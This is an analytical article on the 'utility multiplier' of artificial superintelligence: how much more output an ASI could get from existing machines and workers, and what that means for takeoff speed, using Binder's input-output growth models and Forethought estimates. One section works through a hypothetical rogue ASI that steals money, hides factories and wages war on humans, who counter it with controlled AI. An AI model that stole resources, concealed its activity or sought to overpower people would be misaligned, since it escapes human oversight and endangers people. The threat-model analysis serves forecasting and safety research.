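# The Utility Multiplier of Artificial Superintelligence: Nearer 2 or Nearer 100?

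## What the multiplier measures and where the question comes from

The utility multiplier of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the factor by which output would rise if a superintelligence took charge of existing machines and workers. A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. "Utility" here means usefulness in the everyday sense, not the utility functions of decision theory. Guesses range from about 2 to 100 or more.

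The multiplier bears on the speed of takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI that has transformed the world. Forecasters often split this transition into an intelligence explosion, in which AI does AI research and so AI capability grows rapidly, and an industrial explosion, in which machines build more machines without human labour and physical production grows rapidly. In a rough research note, *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought (2025) expects the industrial explosion to start later and go more slowly, because physical tasks are harder to automate and complex factories take longer to build than AI systems take to train. If so, a very capable AI would for a while have to work with existing factories, mines and people. The multiplier is a guess at how much more the AI could get out of them.

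### One factory under two managements

Suppose a factory makes gearboxes. Its present managers get 1,000 a week out of fifty machine tools and two hundred staff. A superintelligence then takes over scheduling, purchasing, maintenance and quality control, and talks each worker through the job over a headset, but it buys no new machine and hires nobody. If the factory now turns out 3,000 gearboxes a week of the same quality, the multiplier is 3. In symbols,

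Y = m F(K, L)

where Y is output, K the hardware, L the labour, and F(K, L) what the baseline management gets from them. At the baseline m is 1 by definition, and K and L stay fixed throughout.

For a single factory, the definition also has to let materials vary. A factory that makes three times as many gearboxes uses about three times as much steel, so if its steel supply were fixed along with K and L, it could raise output only by scrapping less. This problem mostly goes away for a whole economy, because the mines and steel mills are part of K.

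If F has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both machines and workers doubles output, then m F(K, L) = F(mK, mL). A multiplier of 5 therefore raises output as much as having five times the machines and five times the workers. This is why people use the multiplier when arguing about whether a small, clever actor could outproduce a large, ordinary one.

### Baseline, hardware and output

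A figure for m means little unless we know what the baseline is, which machines it covers, and what counts as output. Made-up figures for the gearbox factory show how much m can change with the baseline and machines alone.

| Who runs the factory | Gearboxes a week | m against present managers | m against human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present managers, existing machines | 1,000 | 1 | 0.67 |
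| Human-level AI, existing machines | 1,500 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Superintelligence, existing machines | 3,000 | 3 | 2 |
| Superintelligence, machines rebuilt from the same resources | 30,000 | 30 | 20 |

The same superintelligence in the same factory can have a multiplier of 2, 3, 20 or 30, depending on what is being measured, so two people who quote 3 and 20 might not disagree about anything.

If the baseline is today's human-run economy, m includes every gain from machine management, such as having managers who never sleep. If the baseline is the same hardware run by human-level AI, m includes only what intelligence beyond the human level adds. Which baseline a forecaster needs depends on what the rest of the model already includes. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimated how fast an economy could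 grow if robots and computers did all the work. Binder used US tables of what 398 industries buy from one another and changed nothing about production except the workers. The resulting doubling time, which is the time an economy or a stock of machines takes to double, was about a year. That is a reasonable baseline for m = 1 with human-level AI in charge, and smarter management would speed up growth further.

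Part of the speed in Binder's result comes from longer operating hours. At his central estimates for the cost of robots and computing, the economy doubles in 1.2 years if plants keep their present hours and in 0.88 years if they all run around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation. Both figures leave out construction delays and depletion. A forecaster who includes the longer hours in m and then applies m to the 0.88-year figure counts them twice.

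On existing hardware, K is fixed and the multiplier is the ratio of the two outputs. Once a superintelligence has redesigned the machines, K is no longer the same, so the comparison has to be output per unit of resources, such as gearboxes per tonne of steel or per hour of work. Forethought draws roughly this line between its stages. In the early stage, AI directs human workers. This needs only advances in cognition, so it could begin soon after AI becomes capable enough, but the gains run out because people can only work so efficiently. Fully autonomous robot factories come next, then nanotechnology, in which very small machines build structures on an atomic scale. New hardware takes time to build, and its multiplier also rises with practice, since many manufactured goods follow a learning curve known as Wright's law, in which unit cost falls by a constant fraction each time cumulative production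 doubles.

Some gains are hard to place on one side of the line. In the third part of his series, Binder assumes that the automated economy uses different equipment but no new technology. It has no offices or driver's cabs, its machines are built more cheaply because they no longer need to last thirty years, and it even returns to production methods from 1947, which used more labour and less machinery for each unit of output. With these changes, his central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months. Most of that gain belongs under new hardware, because the machines still have to be built.

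The choice of output measure probably explains as much of the difference between small and large guesses as anything else. If the factory triples its gearbox production and the price of gearboxes falls by two thirds, the multiplier is 3 in gearboxes and 1 in market value. The multiplier can also be larger in market value than in number of goods, if a superintelligence has the same machines make something that customers value more. When the economy changes enough, prices become a poor measure of output. Machinery makes up 1.1 per cent of present US output and 17.1 per cent of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, but he warns against taking such dollar shares literally, because relative prices would shift substantially during the transition.

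Success at a goal is an even looser measure. Suppose the goal is a working vaccine, and a superintelligence finds one with a hundredth of the laboratories that human researchers would have needed. Its multiplier for that goal is 100, regardless of how much its factories produce per machine. For a steady product such as gearboxes, counting the extra output and counting the resources saved give the same answer if returns to scale are constant. The two counts can differ for a goal that is either reached or missed, and a single good idea can make the ratio of resources almost arbitrarily large. People who disagree about whether m is 2 or 100 should first check whether they have the same kind of task in mind.

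### Related quantities

The AI research speed-up is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it. Forecasters also use different baselines for this measure. Some divide by today's pace of research, others by the pace humans would manage at the same future date without AI. Either way, it measures the pace of work done largely on computers, so a laboratory could speed up its research tenfold and still have little idea how to double the output of a machine that makes gearboxes.

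Extra workers also raise output, but through L rather than m, and estimates often combine the two effects. Forethought puts the total gain from AI-directed human labour at about 10. It multiplies a factor of 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run organisations and 2 for more manual workers, as people who have lost office jobs move into physical work, then rounds the product of 12 to 10. The last factor is an increase in labour, so only the remaining factor of 6 belongs in m.

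Working hours cause the same confusion. Elsewhere in the note, Forethought estimates that a humanoid robot under good direction would do the work of six human labourers, with a factor of three because it works day and night and a factor of two because it works better. Only the factor of two is a gain from direction. But if a superintelligence kept idle machines running by spreading the gearbox factory's two hundred staff over three shifts, that gain would count towards m, because the factory would have no new workers.

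Total factor productivity is the economic measure closest to the multiplier. It is output per combined unit of capital and labour, the A in Y = A F(K, L), and m is the ratio of A under superintelligent direction to A under the baseline. At 1 per cent growth a year, A takes about seventy years to double, so even a multiplier of 2 would be large. Statisticians do not observe A directly. They estimate its growth as the growth in output that measured capital and labour do not account for, which includes the effects of better machines as well as better management.

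Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, break down past growth in total factor productivity in key US sectors and find that it came primarily from improvements in capital productivity. On individual tasks, capital productivity grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour productivity. They argue that the main benefit of automation is that rapidly improving machines take over tasks from slowly improving humans. If they are right, the history of productivity growth is mostly evidence about new hardware, and only weak evidence about how much could be gained by directing existing machines better.

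The equation also assumes that better direction multiplies all output, which economists call a Hicks-neutral gain. It might instead only make labour more effective, so that Y = F(K, aL). With a textbook production function, F = K^(1/3) L^(2/3), doubling a multiplies output by 2^(2/3), or about 1.6, and where machines already run at full capacity it may barely raise output. Binder found no study that settles how much of the productivity gaps between plants is neutral and how much is labour-saving, and he splits them evenly. The labour-saving half then adds little to growth in his model, because robots have already made labour cheap.

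Finally, m is a level effect, not a growth rate, meaning that output rises once, from 1,000 gearboxes a week to 3,000, and stays there. A rate effect makes output grow faster for as long as it lasts. A level effect also raises the growth rate when the factory makes machinery, because more output per machine makes the stock of machines grow faster.

### Where the term comes from

The phrase goes back to comment threads on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of the argument about takeoff. In a post there, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil (2024) argued that a graphics chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second while synapses in the brain fire between one and a hundred times, but that this difference is little evidence of how much faster an AI thinks. A commenter on the post disagreed with Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led work on the AI 2027 scenario.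 The commenter held that an intelligence explosion needs algorithms, computing power, data and robots, and can go no faster than the slowest of them. The slowest is a bottleneck, a necessary step or input that does not improve with the rest and so limits the whole. Kokotajlo agreed about the slowest component and agreed that there were too few robots, but he still expected AI research to go more than ten times as fast as it did then, with possibly several years between the first ASI and a world covered in robots.

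The two then estimated how long industry would take to double. The commenter used China as a yardstick, at 15 per cent growth a year, which doubles an economy in about five years. On this view, doubling the number of robots also means doubling the mines, power stations and machine makers behind them. Kokotajlo guessed that industry under ASI would begin at about twice China's speed and accelerate from there. That starting speed gives a doubling time of roughly two and a half years, close to the commenter's own guess of two. The commenter found this plausible partly because robots could work longer hours. A Chinese employee on a 72-hour week works 43 per cent of the hours in the week, while a robot could work 95 per cent, a 2.2-fold increase that doesn't depend on superior intelligence.

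The multiplier came up when the commenter imagined an ASI that starts with far fewer resources than the humans competing with it, and concluded that it would need a large "utility modifier" to come out ahead. Output here means success in a contest, and the modifier is whatever makes up for the ASI's lack of resources. In a related thread, the same commenter suggested more narrowly that an ASI could get the first round of growth by running existing equipment and supply chains better.

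The term has stayed informal, and few published models have a parameter for it under any name. Writers on superintelligence often don't address its effect on physical production. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, characterises ASI as a system more intelligent and capable than large organisations of humans, and leaves robotics and the other means by which AI might act on the world out of scope. An ASI by this standard would out-think the management of any gearbox factory, but how many more gearboxes the factory would make as a result remains open.

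Forecasters who model industrial growth start instead with the machines, then adjust for intelligence. Forethought observes that US manufacturing produces about half a dollar of value a year for every dollar of its physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. It adds that superhumanly smart direction might shorten this by a factor of 2 to 4. The closest thing to m in a formal model is a channel that Binder calls management. Plants at the 90th percentile of a typical manufacturing industry make about 50 per cent more than the average plant from the same inputs, and he assumes that AI could close about a third of the spread between plants. Very roughly, that is a sixth more output, or an m of 1.2. This figure is low partly because AI in this channel only brings ordinary plants closer to the best ones that humans already run.

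## How the multiplier changes the speed of takeoff

How much a multiplier speeds up takeoff depends on whether the extra output is goods like houses, which don't change the growth rate, or goods like machine tools, which can make more tools. To put numbers on either case, we need to examine the m = 1 baseline, Binder's fully automated economy.

### The baseline economy

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that an AI able to do people's cognitive work could also operate robots. He uses input-output analysis to estimate how fast the resulting economy could grow. Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s to trace what industries buy from one another, and in 1945 he used it to project US steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The latest full US tables cover production in 402 industries in 2017. An entry for aluminium smelting,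 for example, might list the electricity, ore and machining that a smelter buys. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry holds.

The full calculation is in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, where Binder uses the 398 goods and services that have a matching industry in the tables, then adds a robot industry and a computing industry to replace the workers. For every dollar of an industry's yearly output he needs three figures: the materials and services it uses up (A), the equipment and buildings it must have (B), and the yearly cost of replacing what wears out (D). If x is the list of all industries' outputs, and nobody consumes or exports anything, then

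x = A x + D x + B dx/dt

In words, whatever industry does not use up in production or spend on replacements goes into new capacity. John von Neumann worked out the fastest rate at which an economy like this can keep expanding. At that rate every industry grows in step, so dx/dt = g x, and the equation becomes

(I − A − D) x = g B x

where I x is simply x. Solving it gives the maximum growth rate g together with the mix of industries that can sustain it.

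With a single industry, the matrices become ordinary numbers. Suppose a machine builder spends 50 cents on materials and 5 cents on replacements for each dollar of yearly output, and needs 65 cents' worth of machines to produce that dollar. It has 45 cents left for new machines, so it grows at 0.45/0.65, or 0.69 a year. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693) by this growth rate gives a doubling time of about one year.

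The same calculation for the whole US economy, using 2017 methods, gives Binder's doubling time of about a year. If owners reinvest only half of output, the doubling time rises to 20 months, and consumption doubles every 20 months too. Halving reinvestment halves the growth rate, so a 20-month doubling time implies one of about ten months at full reinvestment, close to his estimate for plants that run around the clock. Today's economy grows far more slowly mainly because new factories would have no workers. Americans therefore consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital.

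The one-year figure is fairly robust to changes in the inputs. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, making robots and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years at present operating hours. With round-the-clock operation, costlier mining, a switch away from fossil fuels and moderate building delays, the doubling time is 1.2 years. Binder's calculations for 18 OECD countries, which use coarser data, give similar growth rates. For comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, according to Forethought.

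All of these are maximum rates, though. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder about the series, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that Binder had shown an industrial explosion to be possible but had said very little about how likely it was. This seems a fair description of the mathematics, since von Neumann's equation has no term for what owners want to do with their output. Binder argues that competition favors high reinvestment. If two countries start with equal output and a potential growth rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much after two years.

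The economy would also need some years to reach this pace, because it now makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder holds consumption at today's level and computes the fastest route from the present mix of industries to the ideal one. He tracks energy, which every industry needs and which is slow to expand. The first doubling of energy output takes 4.3 years at present operating hours, or 2.4 years if plants run around the clock. The third takes about 1.5 years at present hours, or 1.1 years around the clock. A one-year baseline is therefore too short for the first few years, when a superintelligence would have little except existing machines to work with.

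### When the gain only raises output

Suppose an economy doubles every year, and a superintelligence multiplies the output of drones, houses and other final goods by m but doesn't change how fast the economy builds new capacity. After t years, final output is m × 2^t times its starting level. An economy without the superintelligence reaches the same output log2(m) years later, so this level effect equals log2(m) doublings. A multiplier of 2 equals one doubling, 10 equals 3.3, and 100 equals 6.6.

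If the economy doubles every year, the difference between a multiplier of 2 and one of 100 equals about 5.6 years of growth. If the economy reinvests half its output and doubles every 20 months, the difference equals 9.4 years. A level effect is more valuable when growth is slower, because an economy without it takes longer to catch up.

Binder remarks that nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. A difference of 5.6 years is modest compared with that uncertainty, but it is an enormous lead for one rival to have over another. Binder also points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles yearly means four times the production. A multiplier of 4 therefore gives a country the same advantage as a two-year lead, and a rival with a multiplier of 100 produces fifty times as much as one with a multiplier of 2 for as long as both grow at the same rate.

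A simplified model in *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows how quickly growth can make up for a small initial investment. Investors divert a fixed share of GDP into a fully automated sector, which then reinvests everything it makes. If they divert 13 per cent of GDP, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they divert 0.1 per cent, it doubles in about twelve. An investment 130 times smaller, a difference of about seven doublings, therefore delays the doubling of total output by about seven years.

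### When the gain goes back into machines

Suppose the superintelligence also gets more out of the industries that make machines, power stations and factories. The simplest growth model for this is Y = A K, in which output is proportional to capital and labour no longer matters. Here A is a single productivity figure, not Binder's table of materials. If owners reinvest a share s of output, capital grows at the rate s A. Better direction multiplies A by m, so it also multiplies the growth rate by m.

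Binder's equation gives the same answer. To represent longer operating hours, he divides each industry's capital requirement by the increase in output per machine and leaves its materials per unit of output alone. A multiplier can enter in the same place. Replacing B with B/m gives

(I − A − D) x = (g/m) B x

and this has the old solution with g exactly m times as large, provided that m is the same in every industry and that machines wear out in proportion to use. If they wear out with age instead, growth rises by slightly more than m.

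His tables contain a partial test of this. Running every plant for all 168 hours of the week raises the growth rate from 0.56 to 1.26 a year and cuts the doubling time from 1.2 years to 0.55. Longer operating hours alone therefore multiply the growth rate by about 2.25, though no real factory could run nonstop, since equipment has to cool and cutting tools wear out.

With full reinvestment and a baseline doubling time of one year, multipliers of 2, 10 and 100 shorten the doubling time to six months, 37 days and just under four days. Under a level effect, the difference between multipliers of 2 and 100 was 5.6 years. When the multiplier raises the growth rate instead, the economy with the higher multiplier doubles fifty times in the time the other takes to double once.

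The four-day figure is almost certainly too fast, even for much better hardware than we have now. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates the shortest doubling time that energy supply would allow. A power system cannot double faster than it generates the energy needed to build a second one. Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate that much, partly because they are designed to last for decades. Binder considers a system with very thin panels that need to last only one year. Assuming decades of engineering progress, he finds that it could generate the energy needed to build it, including storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission, in about ten days. After he adds the factories that make the panels, production delays and the transport of materials, the shortest doubling time is between about ten days and a month. His estimate excludes advanced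 nanotechnology.

The energy limit could be much tighter with existing hardware. In an economy that runs entirely on electricity from today's solar panels, Binder finds that power generation takes about 1.6 years to produce the electricity needed to replace itself, which limits growth to 0.64 a year. Good management can keep panels clean and aimed at the sun, but it can't increase the available sunlight. A multiplier of 10 in every other industry wouldn't remove this limit unless panels also took less electricity to make, so assuming a uniform m favours high estimates.

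### When building takes time

The four-day figure also assumes that new capacity starts work the moment somebody pays for it. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder adds a delay to a one-industry model. The machines that start work today come from the output of some time ago, when the economy was smaller. If the delay is half a year and the economy grows at rate g, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−0.5g). With our one-year baseline and a multiplier m, the growth rate has to satisfy

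g = 0.693 m e^(−0.5g)

Since g appears on both sides of the equation, faster growth partly limits itself. If the economy grows faster, it was smaller half a year ago relative to its present size, so fewer machines arrive now in proportion to that size.

A half-year delay corresponds roughly to a factory that takes a year to build. Builders use materials throughout the project, so the average beam or pump is installed about six months before the factory is finished. Most factories take one to two years, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

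The table gives the results assuming full reinvestment and no depreciation. The last column shows how long the stock of machines takes to grow a thousandfold, which is about ten doublings.

| Multiplier | Head start from a level effect | Doubling time, no delay | Growth rate, half-year delay | Doubling time, half-year delay | Thousandfold growth, half-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 365 days | 0.53 a year | 476 days | 13.0 years |
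| 2 | 1.0 year | 183 days | 0.89 a year | 285 days | 7.8 years |
| 10 | 3.3 years | 37 days | 2.25 a year | 112 days | 3.1 years |
| 100 | 6.6 years | 3.7 days | 5.19 a year | 49 days | 1.3 years |

Because of the delay, a fiftyfold difference in m produces only a roughly sixfold difference in doubling time. In the first of two regimes Binder describes, the delay is short compared with the doubling time, and growth is nearly proportional to output per machine. In the second, the delay is at least as long as the doubling time, and growth depends on output per machine only through its logarithm. An economy with m = 1 is in the first regime, and one with m = 100 is well into the second.

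The one-line equation crudely treats 400 industries as one, but its result is surprisingly close to that of Binder's full model. With round-the-clock operation, the full model grows at 0.79 a year without delays and at 0.58 with half-year delays for both buildings and equipment. The equation gives 0.59 with the same inputs and delays.

The last column suggests that differences between small multipliers matter most in arguments about takeoff. Raising m from 1 to 2 brings thousandfold growth in the stock of machines forward by 5.2 years. Raising it from 2 to 10 brings that growth forward by another 4.7 years, and from 10 to 100 by only 1.7. People who think m is 10 or 100 therefore agree that such growth could happen within a few years, while those who think m is barely above 1 expect it to take more than a decade.

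Doubling the multiplier speeds up takeoff more than halving the delay at m = 2, but less at m = 100. At m = 2, doubling the multiplier cuts the doubling time from 285 days to 183, while halving the delay from six months to three cuts it only to 238. At m = 100, doubling the multiplier cuts the doubling time from 49 days to 41, while halving the delay cuts it to 30. Forecasting the speed of takeoff requires a separate figure for the delay because it can't be inferred from m. For example, a construction crew that finishes twice as many factories a year contributes to m whether it works on several at once or finishes each one sooner.

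Physical processes take time, which limits how far AI could cut the delay. In one scenario, Binder removes all the time spent on regulation and paperwork and lets AI match the fastest construction times on record. He shortens most production cycles and the start-up period of heavy plants by a factor of about three, and shipping by a factor of 1.3 to 3. He shortens farming and forestry by only 20 per cent, because crops need time to grow. Even with perfectly scheduled deliveries, a superintelligence would also have to wait for concrete to harden and furnace linings to cure.

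### A small superintelligence against a large economy

The LessWrong commenter who wanted a large "utility modifier" imagined a rogue ASI that steals $1 billion and secretly builds factories, which double every two years. Humans openly invest $100 billion, which doubles every four years. After ten years, the ASI has $32 billion from five doublings, and the humans have about $566 billion from two and a half. (The commenter counted only two doublings for the humans and wrote $400 billion.) The humans then notice the unregistered factories, and a war begins.

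The ASI must get about 18 times as much out of each dollar of equipment as the humans do to match their resources at that moment. It loses badly if m is 2, but has more than five times its opponents' effective strength if m is 100. The multiplier it needs also depends on how quickly the humans' resources double, which the commenter was unsure about. It needs 12.5 if they double every five years and 31.5 if they double every three.

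The ASI could also wait. Without any multiplier, it would catch up after about 27 years. Each doubling of m shortens the wait by four years, so it would take about 23 years with a multiplier of 2 and about 13 with a multiplier of 10. An ASI that has to hide its factories might not be able to wait that long.

So far, the multiplier has been a level effect, which the ASI uses on the day of the war but not while it builds. If its better direction also speeds up construction, it needs a far smaller multiplier. Turning $1 billion into $566 billion in ten years takes about nine doublings, or one every 13 months instead of every two years. Ignoring building delays, a multiplier of 1.8 on the growth rate is enough. If the two-year doubling time already includes a half-year delay, the requirement rises to about 2.1. For the same contest, the ASI therefore needs a multiplier of 18 if it can't reinvest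 what it gains, but only about 2 if it can. In the commenter's example, the ASI's growth rate is already twice the humans'.

However, the humans also have AI. The commenter expected them to use the same technology in a controlled form, through weaker or specialised models, or by giving a model tasks one at a time with no memory of earlier ones. The ratio of the two multipliers decides the contest. If controlled AI triples what the humans get from their equipment by the day of the war, the ASI needs a multiplier of about 53 instead of 18.

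### The multiplier in takeoff models

Several recent models of takeoff leave out m, mainly because they describe AI research rather than factories. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the equation many of them share, dA/dt = k A^r, where A is an AI system's capability and r measures how strongly capability feeds back into further progress. Capability grows exponentially if r = 1, while for r above 1 the formula gives infinite capability at a finite date (a vertical asymptote).

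Forethought describes a model of this kind by Davidson and colleagues (2026), in which A stands for computational efficiency. If AI can do research as well as a human, total AI labour is the available computing power multiplied by A. Doubling A is then like having twice as many researchers of the same quality. Forethought notes that this describes an explosion of labour more than of intelligence, and suggests this is something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming smarter.

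*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency, which determines how much automated research labour the available chips supply, from capability, the share α of research tasks that AI can do. While humans still do some of the tasks, they limit research capacity to at most L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)), no matter how much computing power there is. Here L is human labour and σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. A superintelligence that did the same tasks as a human-level AI, only far better, would have the same α, so its advantage could enter the model only as extra researchers.

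*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) comes closer because it models production. To build intuition for one of its results, it uses the Y = A K model with a fixed savings rate, the same form that produced the rate effect above. Productivity in the model rises as the economy accumulates data. If A increases with output as Y^ω, for any ω above zero, output becomes unbounded in finite time. A constant multiplier, even m = 100, only makes exponential growth faster, whereas a multiplier that rises with every unit produced, as a learning curve might imply, could make the growth rate increase over time.

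Building delays would keep even that kind of growth finite. Forethought's main result is that growth cannot reach a vertical asymptote, however large the improvements, unless what it calls the generation time rapidly approaches zero. The generation time is the time from one AI system to its improved successor. Forethought's paper is about AI research, but the argument carries over to factories if we treat the building delay as the generation time. With a fixed half-year delay, everything that starts work in the next six months comes from output the economy has already produced. An ever-rising multiplier could make each round of building much larger than the last, but each round would still take half a year.

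## The case for a multiplier near 2

The case for a multiplier near 2 rests on the view that thinking is only a small part of making things. A superintelligence in charge of the gearbox factory would still have fifty machine tools, and if the present managers already run them competently, there may be little left to gain. The case depends on four premises: most output depends on matter, energy and time; competent people already capture most of what thinking can add; further thinking brings diminishing returns; and some events cannot be predicted, however clever the forecaster.

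None of the works that defend these premises gives 2 as an estimate for a superintelligence. Most don't discuss output from fixed hardware at all, so the figure is an interpretation of their arguments. A multiplier of around 2 follows if performance has a ceiling and competent people are already about halfway there. Similarly, a machine tool that cuts metal for half the hours in the week can at most double its output at the same cutting speed.

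### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate, which Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to accumulated knowledge and tools. By this reasoning, a very capable AI with only today's tools would have roughly the power those tools allow. Their later essay *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that a long causal chain runs from AI capability to its effects on society.

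*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, makes the obvious objection that people developed those tools by thinking. The objection matters more for new hardware than for existing hardware, since somebody has to build a better machine tool before it can cut anything. As long as a superintelligence has only the existing machines, the distinction between capability and power still favours a low multiplier.

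Even then, physical limits apply to a particular way of working. If the machine tools could cut faster along a different path, or if a redesigned gearbox needed a third as much cutting, output could more than double without new machines.

### What competent people leave undone

The economist Noah Smith asked in September 2026 why very capable AI had changed so little. An AI model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics, yet jobs and daily life looked much as before. One possible answer came from François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning. He conjectured that intelligence has an upper bound, much as a ball can only get so round, and that clever people with good tools can already get most of the way to it.

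Smith took the idea seriously but still expected large productivity gains, for reasons that don't require AI to be much smarter than people. AI can run in many copies, learn skilled workers' unwritten tricks, and perhaps find regularities too complicated for a human to grasp. The copies count as extra labour in L, while the unwritten tricks belong in m. If a rare-earth refinery put sensors on its equipment and workers, AI could suggest small changes to the process, drop the ones that failed and try again with the same tanks and pumps.

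Narayanan and Kapoor see less room for improvement. They accept that machines far outperform people at chess, but they attribute this to speed, which they think is irrelevant in most areas. They expect many real tasks to have a high "irreducible error", which remains however good the decision-maker is because the process is partly random. They think trained people are already close to this limit.

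Protein structure prediction is a good counterexample to the idea that a plateau in human performance marks the limit of what is possible. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, human methods had levelled off at about 40 per cent accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent. The obstacle was the human methods themselves, not speed. People at such a plateau may be unable to tell whether they have reached a limit of their methods or of the problem itself.

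Part of this dispute is about the baseline. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people with AI's help. According to the reply, this credits every improvement in AI to the human side. If the baseline is a manager who follows the advice of the same superintelligence, m is 1 by construction, even if the factory now makes ten times as many gearboxes.

The mathematical results of 2026 are probably the best evidence that experts leave a lot undone. AI settled the Jacobian conjecture and an important open question in quantum cryptography. These are large gains from thought alone, but they came in fields that need almost no hardware. A proof is finished once somebody has written it down and checked it, whereas a factory with a better production schedule still has to run the work through its fifty machine tools. The results are therefore weak evidence about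 how many undiscovered ideas would help an existing machine make more gearboxes.

### Research compared with ordinary labour

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett use economic statistics to reach a similar position. They argue that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy, and much less by making discoveries. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9 per cent a year from 1988 to 2022. They attribute about half of this growth to more capital per worker and only about a fifth to research and development (R&D).

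They don't estimate m, but their elasticities allow a rough calculation. An elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by 1 per cent. They put it at about 0.6 for labour, and suggest that the figure for R&D is about a fifth of that, or 0.12. They also mention a higher figure of 0.3, which assumes that R&D drives all growth in total factor productivity, though they consider that assumption unsupported. If research effort rises by a factor of n and the elasticity e stays constant, output rises by a factor of n^e.

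| Increase in research effort | Output multiplier, elasticity 0.12 | Output multiplier, elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 100 times | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 times | 2.3 | 7.9 |

At the lower elasticity, a thousandfold increase in research little more than doubles output. Some of that gain would require new machines, so the gain from existing machines would be smaller. This is about the closest published numbers come to a derivation of 2.

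This derivation is crude, however. Economists estimate these elasticities from modest changes in the amount of human research, and a superintelligence might have ideas that no number of human researchers would have. Erdil and Barnett's accounts also leave about 0.4 percentage points of yearly growth for better management, learning by doing and the spread of knowledge, which a superintelligence could probably speed up without formal research.

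A low multiplier is compatible with very fast growth. Erdil and Barnett think that broad automation could make the economy grow at least ten times as fast as today, because AI can supply labour in bulk and the larger economy can reinvest its output. In Y = m F(K, L), this growth comes mostly from capital (K) and labour (L) rather than from the multiplier (m).

### Returns to thinking in chess

People who expect falling returns to intelligence often cite chess, where researchers can change how much a program thinks and keep everything else the same. The Elo scale measures a player's strength from results. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player should average

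1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points a game, where a win is worth one point and a draw half a point.

A chess program looks ahead through a tree of possible moves that grows exponentially with depth. If each side has ten options per turn, looking four turns ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six turns ahead means examining a million. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that each tenfold increase in computing power came with a gain of 242 rating points. Rating therefore rises with the logarithm of computing power. The eighth tenfold increase adds about as many points as the first but requires ten million times as much extra computing power.

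For the chess program Stockfish, *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses a steeper rule, equivalent to about 99 points for each doubling of speed. The strongest programs gain less. In *Time odds matches*, where engines played against themselves with different amounts of thinking time, Stockfish 14 gained only 114 points between one second and sixteen, compared with 396 at 99 points a doubling. When the sixteen-second version played the eight-second one, 89 per cent of games were draws. The program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) rises from 1,658 points with no search to 3,251 with 100,000 searches a move, but the last tenfold increase in search adds only 137.

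If running a factory is like this, a superintelligence could think a thousand times as hard about the schedule and gain only a few small improvements. But a logarithmic gain in rating can still win a player many more games. Ten times the computing adds 242 points, which multiplies a player's odds by 10^(242/400), or about four, so a player who starts level should then score about 80 per cent. In 2021 the best program's rating was 665 points above the highest any human had reached, Magnus Carlsen's peak, which implies a score of about 98 per cent against him at that peak.

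A 665-point lead raises a player's score from 50 per cent to 98, which is slightly less than double, and even perfect play would only double it. Measured in resources, the multiplier is very large, because by the 242-point rule the weaker player would need about 560 times as much computing to catch up. Someone thinking about a war will care about the odds of winning, but someone thinking about making gearboxes can't apply either figure directly, because a factory has no opponent.

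Thompson and colleagues also looked at work with more economic value. A tenfold increase in computing power improved three-day weather forecasts by a third of a degree. At the oil company BP, the same increase was associated with a rise of 43 percentage points in the share of wells that succeeded, though the effect varied a lot between companies. With that rise, a company that began with a 40 per cent success rate would have about double the successes from the same number of wells. Even if every well succeeded, it would have only 2.5 times as many. This ratio is close to what m measures, and its ceiling is low. But it counts all successful wells equally, and better choices might also lead the company to larger fields.

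Chess is also unusually closed, because the rules are fixed and a player can't make new tools. A factory manager, by contrast, can combine two operations, change the product, or use the factory's machine tools to make better clamps.

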